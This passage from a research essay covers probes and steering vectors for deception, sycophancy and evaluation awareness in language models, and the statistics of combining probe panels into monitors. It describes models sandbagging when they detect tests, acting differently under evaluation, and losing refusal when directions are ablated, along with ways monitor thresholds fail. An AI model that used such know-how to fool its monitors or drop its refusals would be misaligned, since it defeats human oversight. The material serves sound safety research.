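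Much of this apparent independence may come from the starting rates. Without steering, the model agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. If one mechanism controlled both kinds of agreement, steering towards sycophantic agreement should also increase agreement with true claims, but that rate was already near its maximum. Steering away from genuine agreement should also reduce agreement with false claims, but that rate was already near zero. The small effect of steering one kind of agreement on the other is therefore compatible with a single mechanism.

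A harder test, using questions based on common misconceptions, avoided most of this problem. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering towards sycophantic agreement still affected that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others, and steering towards genuine agreement affected its target 2.9 times as much. These results are better evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are at least partly separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the part of each behaviour's direction that it shared with the other two, and the remainder still steered its target selectively.

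### Similar directions with little effect

Two directions can be similar without controlling any common behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together test a direction better than either alone. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues built vectors to make models admit that a hint had influenced them. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors came from layers 3 to 16, and those from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64. Steering with them had almost no effect on two datasets and at most a small effect on the third. Stronger steering might have worked, since the strongest setting produced a marginal effect in a related test.

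Dissimilar vectors can also have similar effects. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues optimised vectors to make Gemma-3 12B mention the hint. These vectors had cosines of at most 0.03 in magnitude with vectors computed from mean differences, yet the different methods increased how often the model mentioned the hint by similar amounts on each dataset. On the dataset with the largest effects, all four methods raised the rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. However, the reported cosines are for vectors from another dataset, where the effects were smaller.

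*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering there along the probes' directions failed. Steering worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

Ying and colleagues compared shared and specific directions for truth. They first applied iterative nullspace projection to all kinds of truth together to get a series of general directions. They then applied it to what remained in the activations, one kind at a time, to get the specific directions. To test the directions, they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions and compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

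Steering along the specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05 and 0.93. Steering along a direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference more than steering along the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes information about facts and sycophancy, and that a general probe may just combine specific directions that the model uses separately.

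Both suggestions are reasonable, but the test measured only factual answers, so it couldn't have shown whether steering along the general direction changed how often the model gave in to users. A test of whether the direction links truthfulness and sycophancy would have to measure both.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate failure

A model that detects a test may deliberately underperform on it, so probes for evaluation awareness and deliberate failure could correlate for behavioural reasons. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A direction for evaluation awareness distinguished test-like prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.81 on new wordings. But scores along that direction didn't predict which questions the model deliberately failed (AUROC 0.54), and steering along it changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, no more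 than steering along random directions did.

This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The steering was so gentle that it hardly changed the model's output probabilities. The experiment's two ways of identifying deliberate failures also agreed on only 54% of questions, so a probe could match one perfectly and still do little better than chance on the other.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied a model fine-tuned to behave differently during evaluations, using separate probes for recognising the situation and for choosing an action. Steering along a situation direction made the model act more as it would during an evaluation, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being tested. This doesn't contradict the forum result, because fine-tuning may have created the link between that direction and the model's behaviour.

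The same study steered Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, with directions built from several pairs of contrasting prompts. A direction built from fictional and real scenarios changed both evaluation awareness and harmfulness. Another, built from prompts that nudged the model to consider whether it was being tested, moved awareness up or down but reduced harm at every steering strength. The apparent link between awareness and harm therefore depended on the prompts used to build the direction, so a single steering vector is not enough to establish it.

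### Orthogonal but not independent

Ablating one direction has no immediate effect on the score along a perpendicular direction, but it can still change that score through later layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this on the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. They started with the usual difference-of-means direction and used gradient descent to find another refusal direction perpendicular to it. They then ablated each in turn and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer, over 128 harmful requests.

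Ablating either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. Since the directions were perpendicular, the ablation couldn't have caused this reduction directly. Each direction must have influenced later computations that changed the activations along the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are independent in this sense if ablating either leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer:

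$$\cos(h^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(h^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(h^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(h^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu)$$

Penalising violations of this rule during the search produced several approximately independent directions in each model. Ablating any one of them made the model comply with harmful requests more often than ablating a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together increased compliance further, and ablating four or more increased it more than ablating the difference-of-means direction did.

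These directions are independent in representation, yet they all control refusal. Deception and sycophancy directions could likewise be perpendicular and have no effect on each other's representation, but still both make the model lie. The criterion is a good test of whether two directions interact inside the model, but their effects on behaviour should be measured separately.

### Detection, steering and removal

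A 2026 forum proposal treats detection, steering and removal as three separate tests of a direction. A direction can pass the first two and fail the third. Suppose, for example, that moving an activation by 1 along a direction c makes the model lie. In the training data, deceptive replies are also more formal, which shifts their activations by 2 along a perpendicular direction k that has no effect on lying. The mean difference between deceptive and honest replies then has length 2.24, and most of it comes from formality.

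- **Detection** works on new replies that differ only in honesty, because the mean difference has some weight on c.
- **Steering** works if the dose is large enough. Moving an activation by 2.24 along the mean difference moves it by 1 along c, enough to make the model lie.
- **Removal** mostly fails. Ablating the mean difference removes only 20% of the variation along c, so the model can still lie.

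Ablation can even have the opposite of its intended effect, because it also shifts each activation along c by −0.4 for every unit of formality. In the forum tests, ablating a difference-of-means refusal direction in Gemma-2 increased refusals by 3 percentage points, when it should have reduced them. Ablating a direction computed after removing the largest source of variation within each class reduced refusals by 17 points. The proposal uses the cosine between the original and cleaned directions to choose between them, with a threshold of 0.80. That threshold came from the same few models and behaviours as the test results, so it may not work for others.

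The proposal is too strict in counting only removal as proof that a direction controls a behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues' results show that a model can have several directions for the same behaviour, so removing one may leave the others in place. Successful steering shows that changing a direction can change the behaviour, and successful removal shows that the behaviour normally depends on it. For a shared direction, each test needs to cover both lying and flattery. If steering changes both but removal changes only lying, the model may not normally use the direction to flatter.

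### Unnatural activations

A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a weak push may not overcome the model's usual behaviour, while a strong one can produce activations unlike those in training and make the text incoherent. The right strength may also differ between prompts. A model disrupted in this way produces more false statements, which a judge could mistake for deception.

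Straight-line steering can cause this problem even between two natural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations that lay along a curve and represented the mean of a normal distribution. Moving in a straight line between two points on the curve produced predictions that didn't match any of the distributions with the intended spread. Moving along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target.

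One way to check an intervention is to compare the altered activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions on Gemma 3. The altered activations had cosines above 0.99 with the originals, and their norms were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original norms. Between pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of cosines ranged from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of norm ratios ranged from 0.90 to 1.11. The paper concludes that the interventions stayed within the natural range, but any cosine between 0.99 and 0.997 would fall outside it.

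Cosines are also a lenient test when activations share a large common vector. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the natural standard deviation along a perpendicular direction is 0.5. If we move the activation by 5 along that direction, the cosine between the new and original activations is 0.999, even though the move is ten standard deviations. It is better to report the size of an intervention in standard deviations along the direction it changes.

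Damage to the model's general ability has to be measured separately. In Armstrong's study, ablating the shared direction at every token of Gemma-2-27B multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 15. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 23 percentage points. Ablating the direction at every token except the first raised perplexity by only 10% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and the coupling still disappeared. Across models, ablation at every token did the most damage when the shared direction lay close to the direction of greatest variance in ordinary text. Intervening on the part shared by two probes carries the same risk, because they may share a high-variance direction.

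### Effects that cancel or stay hidden

The average effect of steering can hide changes in individual replies. When Nguyen, Cox and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B on difficult science questions, 22% of its replies started to mention a professor's hint and 16% stopped doing so, for a net increase of 6 percentage points. Steering along a direction shared by deception and sycophancy could similarly increase lying in some conversations and reduce it in others. Reporting both kinds of change, and comparing them with the changes under random steering, would reveal such opposing effects.

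Jayabahu steered models that had learned to deceive rivals about a secret bit. Pushing every activation towards "1" helps when the true bit is 1 and hurts when it is 0, so the effects can cancel. Jayabahu therefore also tried choosing the direction of the push according to the true bit. One of the models never told rivals the truth, so steering could increase its honesty but not reduce it. At doses of up to 8.6% of the typical activation norm, steering along the truth direction had no consistent effect on this model.

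Other components may also compensate for an ablation. In several of Armstrong's models, the ten most important attention heads accounted for all of the coupling. Disabling them reversed it, leaving −15% to −36%, because the remaining heads pushed the second answer the other way. If ablating a direction shared by deception and sycophancy changes neither behaviour, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another way to produce the same replies. Searching for further directions that affect both behaviours and ablating them together, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for refusal, can help distinguish these possibilities.

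## Reading several probes together

When an operator runs a deception probe and a sycophancy probe on the same conversation and both scores are high, their combined meaning depends on the within-behaviour correlation. If the scores share noise, the second adds less information to the first, but it can also be used to measure the noise in the first.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that two probes both aim to detect deception. Let s be the list of their scores for one conversation, μ₁ and μ₀ the average lists for deceptive and honest conversations, and C the covariance matrix of the scores within each class. If the scores in both classes follow a joint normal distribution with the same C, the log-likelihood ratio is

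$$L=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top C^{-1}\left(s-\tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0)\right)$$

The scores are e^L times as likely in a deceptive conversation as in an honest one. No other way of combining the scores ranks conversations better than L. Assuming independence means setting the off-diagonal entries of C to zero, which makes L the sum of the two probes' separate log-likelihood ratios.

For example, suppose each probe separates the classes by 2 within-class standard deviations, and both scores are one standard deviation above the midpoint between the classes. One score alone multiplies the odds of deception by 7.4. An operator who assumes the scores are independent adds their log-likelihood ratios, which multiplies the odds by 55. If the scores correlate at 0.8 within each class, the correct factor is only 9.2. If 1% of conversations are deceptive, the operator puts the probability of deception at 36%, when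 it is really 8.5%.

The mistake does not affect the ranking here because both rules add two equally good scores. It usually does affect the ranking when one probe is better than the other. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, describe the same two outcomes for neurons, where a decoder that ignores correlated noise may lose no information or a great deal.

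### Redundancy and noise cancellation

Let d_a and d_b be the two probes' separations in within-class standard deviations, and ρ their within-class correlation. The best combination has a separation D given by

$$D^2=d_a^2+\frac{(d_b-\rho\,d_a)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The fraction is what probe b adds. The table applies the formula to four cases. It also gives the overall score correlation, assuming equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations.

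| Case | Within-class correlation | Overall correlation | Combined separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe alone | | | 2.00 | 0.921 |
| Both detect deception, independent noise | 0 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 0.977 |
| Both detect deception, shared noise | 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.11 | 0.932 |
| Only one detects deception, shared noise | 0.8 | 0.57 | 3.33 | 0.991 |

When the probes' noise is independent, averaging their scores keeps the signal and cancels some of the noise. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses this case to show that two variables can look redundant and still separate the classes better together than either does alone. The variables in its example correlate only because both differ between the classes. At a within-class correlation of 0.8, most of the benefit of averaging disappears, and at 1 the probes are truly redundant.

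In the last row, adding a probe that can't detect deception improves detection more than adding a good one does. Suppose the added probe is a sycophancy probe that doesn't respond to deception, and that the prompt's format shifts both scores. Subtracting 0.8 times the sycophancy score from the deception score leaves the difference between the classes at 2 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, so the separation rises from 2 to 3.33 standard deviations. The same thing happens in Haufe and colleagues' brain recordings, where one channel measures only the heartbeat that contaminates the other.

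A moderately accurate probe can be less useful than a blind one. If probe b separates the classes by 1.6, it has an AUROC of 0.87 on its own, but d_b − ρd_a is 1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, so it adds nothing to probe a. The overall correlation is a poor guide to how much a second probe adds. In the table, overall correlations of 0.50 and 0.57 go with large improvements, so the running example's 0.6 would not be a reason to drop either probe.

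Research on medical risk scores can appear to contradict the table. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports that the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors increased from −0.2 to 0.4, although both predictors raised the risk. The AUROC rose because the study fixed each predictor's adjusted odds ratio, and therefore its weight in the combined score, so each predictor's separation on its own grew with the correlation. For probes, it makes more sense to fix the separations, because they are measured before the probes are combined.

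### Adding more probes

If k equally good probes all have the same pairwise within-class correlation ρ, their average has the separation of

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent probes. Ten probes that correlate at 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones. Panels of language models that judge text have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, even when all ten agreed.

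Small correlations matter in large panels. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* simulates 40 blood markers, each of which detects 32% of cancers with 5% false alarms. If the markers are independent, requiring seven positive markers detects at least 99% of cancers with 1% false alarms. Detection falls to 94% at an average correlation of 0.05 and to 84% at 0.15.

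A weighted sum of scores from linear probes on one activation is itself the score of a linear probe, whose direction is the same weighted sum of their directions. Combining scores this way therefore can't separate the classes better than the best single linear probe for that activation. It can still help in practice, because the individual probes may be far from the best one. For instance, a difference-of-means probe isn't fitted to cancel noise. Probes at other layers or tokens can add information that the activation lacks.

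Noise along the signal direction imposes a ceiling even on an unlimited number of readings. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the formula for neurons. In terms of separation, if D₀ is the value without this noise and ε is its strength,

$$D^2=\frac{D_0^2}{1+\varepsilon D_0^2}<\frac1\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, D stays below 3.2 however large D₀ becomes.

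Many pipelines don't estimate correlations. *Telling FIBS* averages the outputs of probes at six layers with equal weights. This avoids fitting anything to the test data, but it would be inefficient if five of the layers gave nearly identical scores. The remaining layer would get one sixth of the weight, when it should get about half if it were as accurate as the others and independent of them.

### How often several probes raise an alarm

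Operators often set a threshold on each probe instead of combining the scores. If ten independent probes each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one fires on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of innocent conversations. If all ten always fire together, the rate is 1%. When at least two probes must fire to flag a conversation, dependence raises the false-alarm rate instead of lowering it, as the table shows for jointly normal scores.

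| Correlation among innocent conversations | At least one of ten fires | Two probes both fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.8, for every pair | 4.0% | 0.38% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

Correlation between probes reduces false alarms for an operator who acts on any alarm, but increases them for one who waits for two. At a correlation of 0.8, two probes both fire on about one innocent conversation in 265, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent.

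The correlation between alarms is smaller than the correlation between scores. If p_a and p_b are the two false-alarm rates and φ is the correlation between the yes-or-no alarms, both fire at a rate of

$$p_ap_b+\varphi\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_b(1-p_b)}$$

In this example φ is 0.37. Putting the score correlation of 0.8 into the formula would give 0.8%, about twice the true rate.

Repeated scoring creates more chances for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% per task if an agent makes ten independent attempts. If the attempts are not independent, the rate per task can be anywhere from p to np, up to 100%, where p is the rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts. Ten probes that each check ten steps at a 1% false-alarm rate have 100 chances to fire, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%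 if all the checks are independent.

### Thresholds from joint data

A safe way to keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 1% is to give each of ten probes a rate of 0.1%. This works however the probes are correlated, but when they are correlated it makes the thresholds stricter than necessary. The alternative is to score the same innocent conversations with all ten probes, standardise the scores, take the highest for each conversation, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima. If every pair of probes correlates at 0.8, each probe can then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. For a probe with a separation of 2, this raises the detection rate from 14% to 19%.

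Joint thresholds need enough independent conversations. Gao calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ takes at least

$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

innocent cases. At 95% confidence, that is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. In one of Gao's benchmarks there were only 23, too few to certify even 10%, so the procedure declined to set a threshold. Several conversations built from one template may count as only one case.

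Dividing the budget does not protect against thresholds that are individually wrong. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, divided the budget for a monitor that tracked several statistics of a model's activations during training. Wang calibrated the monitor on two healthy training runs, which is very few, and tested it on a third. It still raised false alarms on the healthy runs left out.

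### When the inputs change

A threshold depends on the conversations used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a jailbreak detector calibrated on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false-alarm rate on real chatbot traffic. Gao measured such a gap in a monitor that detects when agents follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Another monitor in the same experiment had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at its threshold for 5% false alarms.

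Combined scores can also fail when the correlation between the probes changes, because their weights depend on it. One example is the rule that subtracts 0.8 times the sycophancy score from the deception score. If the two scores keep their means and variances on new traffic but correlate at only 0.2, the standard deviation of the combined score rises from 0.6 to 1.15. The separation falls from 3.33 to 1.74, and a threshold set for 1% false alarms now gives 11%. This separation is worse than that of the deception probe alone, which the rule beats only while the correlation stays above 0.4. Monitoring each probe separately would not reveal the problem, since neither score's distribution has changed.

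An operator can routinely recompute the correlation between probe scores on new traffic, because this requires no labels. But the overall correlation also changes when a behaviour becomes more or less common, so a change is a reason to label a fresh sample and re-estimate the within-class covariance, the weights and the threshold.

### Seven traits against one axis

Small differences between a panel's scores can carry important information. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by using a fine-tuned model's movement along their seven trait directions to predict how often it gave misaligned answers. They fitted a separate predictor for each of four models on four training datasets, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

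The table compares the whole profile with movement along the main axis alone. A random forest averages many decision trees and can use combinations of its inputs. Ridge regression is a linear fit that penalizes large weights.

| Input | Predictor | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | Random forest | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis alone | Random forest | 0.939 | 18.9% | 4.8% |
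| All seven traits | Ridge regression | 0.936 | 16.6% | 21.1% |

The same predictor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints when it used the seven traits and 41 when it used the main axis. So although the axis explained 78.6% of the variance, the rest contained information useful for detection. Two Llama runs moved about equally far along the axis but had different seven-trait profiles, and one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time while the other did so 29.2% of the time.

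Having seven numbers instead of one does not by itself explain the advantage. With a random forest, seven directions for unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. Some of the advantage may come from differences between models, because the pooled main axis has a cosine of only 0.81 with Qwen's own. The ridge result shows that the extra information was hard to use with a linear rule. The checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, but resampling whole runs still gave separate 95% intervals for the share missed, with 0.4% to 3.6% for the profile and 7.8% to 32.1% for the axis.

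Reading the seven numbers as seven separate behaviours would be a mistake, because honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone reproduced the full panel's decisions, and the traits' importance rankings had almost nothing in common from one model to another. Nghiem and colleagues describe the traits as a joint coordinate system. An operator could reasonably keep all seven for detection without claiming that any of them measures the trait it is named after.

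The threshold again transferred less well than the ranking. The predictors had been fitted to models trained through small add-on weight matrices. When Nghiem and colleagues applied them to models whose full weights had been trained, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose to about 22%.

### Probes on different models

Putting the second probe on another model seems a natural way to get independent evidence, because the two probes then share no activations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with truth probes on 15 open models from five families. It measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both probes classify as true. The formula for joint alarms applies here too, with each probe's false-alarm rate replaced by the rate at which it classifies false claims as true.

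The probes' errors still correlated at 0.28 on average for difference-of-means probes. Gorbett and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each claim was true, adjusting the thresholds so that the models accepted as many claims as the probes did. The errors in those answers correlated at 0.25. False agreement was lower for the probes (9.1% against 13.3%), almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Independent errors would produce false agreement of 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes, while correlation added a similar amount to each, 4.0 percentage points for the answers and 3.7 for the probes.

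These correlations can't come from a high-variance direction or a large norm in a shared activation, since the probes don't share an activation. Some claims may mislead many models, and models trained on similar text may represent those claims similarly. The probes were also trained on the same examples. Fitting them on separate halves of the data reduced the error correlation by 0.04 for logistic probes and not at all for difference-of-means probes, so shared examples explain little of the correlation.

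Choosing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for difference-of-means probes, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Improving accuracy can reduce false agreement more than lowering the correlation does. By the formula, two probes that each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.28, falsely agree on 8.5% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.18 lowers this to 6.9%, while reducing both error rates to 15% instead lowers it to 5.8%.

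A monitor that reads the text can be a better second check than another probe. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

Specialised probes are another option when the threat is known. Natarajan and colleagues raised the mean AUROC over ten deception datasets from 0.689 to 0.721 by choosing one better general probe, and to 0.797 by choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they chose the specialised probes after seeing the test results. If each of their 16 deception-specific probes had a false alarm rate of 1%, running them all and acting on any alarm would raise the overall rate to as much as 16%.

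### Reporting a panel

A correlation matrix is the natural summary of a panel, but readers can't interpret it without knowing how its authors produced it. A useful report would include the following:

- The inputs: where the conversations came from, how many there were, how many independent topics or templates they covered, and how common each behaviour was.
- The probes: the model, layer, fitting method and pooling rule, and the contrast in each probe's training examples. "Trained on honest and deceptive system prompts" is more informative than "deception probe".
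- Every pairwise correlation, including the small ones, with a confidence interval that allows for clustering. Ten probes have 45 pairs, so reporting only the largest correlation exaggerates the typical one.
- A baseline for each correlation, from probes refitted in the same way on shuffled or control labels.
- The within-behaviour correlation, with the number of conversations in each combination of behaviours.
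- Each probe's AUROC for every behaviour in the panel, and the observed rates of single and joint false alarms at the thresholds in use.

The wording should go no further than the measurements. The table gives examples for the running case.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Score correlation of 0.6 | "The two scores rise and fall together on these conversations." |
| Correlation well above the shuffled-label baseline | "They do so more than probes fitted to meaningless labels." |
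| Correlation remains within each combination of behaviours | "The scores share variation that the behaviour labels do not explain." |
| Ratings of the replies correlate | "The model deceives more often in conversations in which it flatters." |
| Steering one direction changes both rated behaviours, and control directions do not | "Changing this direction changes both behaviours in this model." |

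Even the last row doesn't establish that sycophancy and deception share a mechanism, because a direction can affect two behaviours through separate later computations. A correlation matrix alone shows only that the probes' scores are correlated, which isn't enough to call the behaviours correlated.
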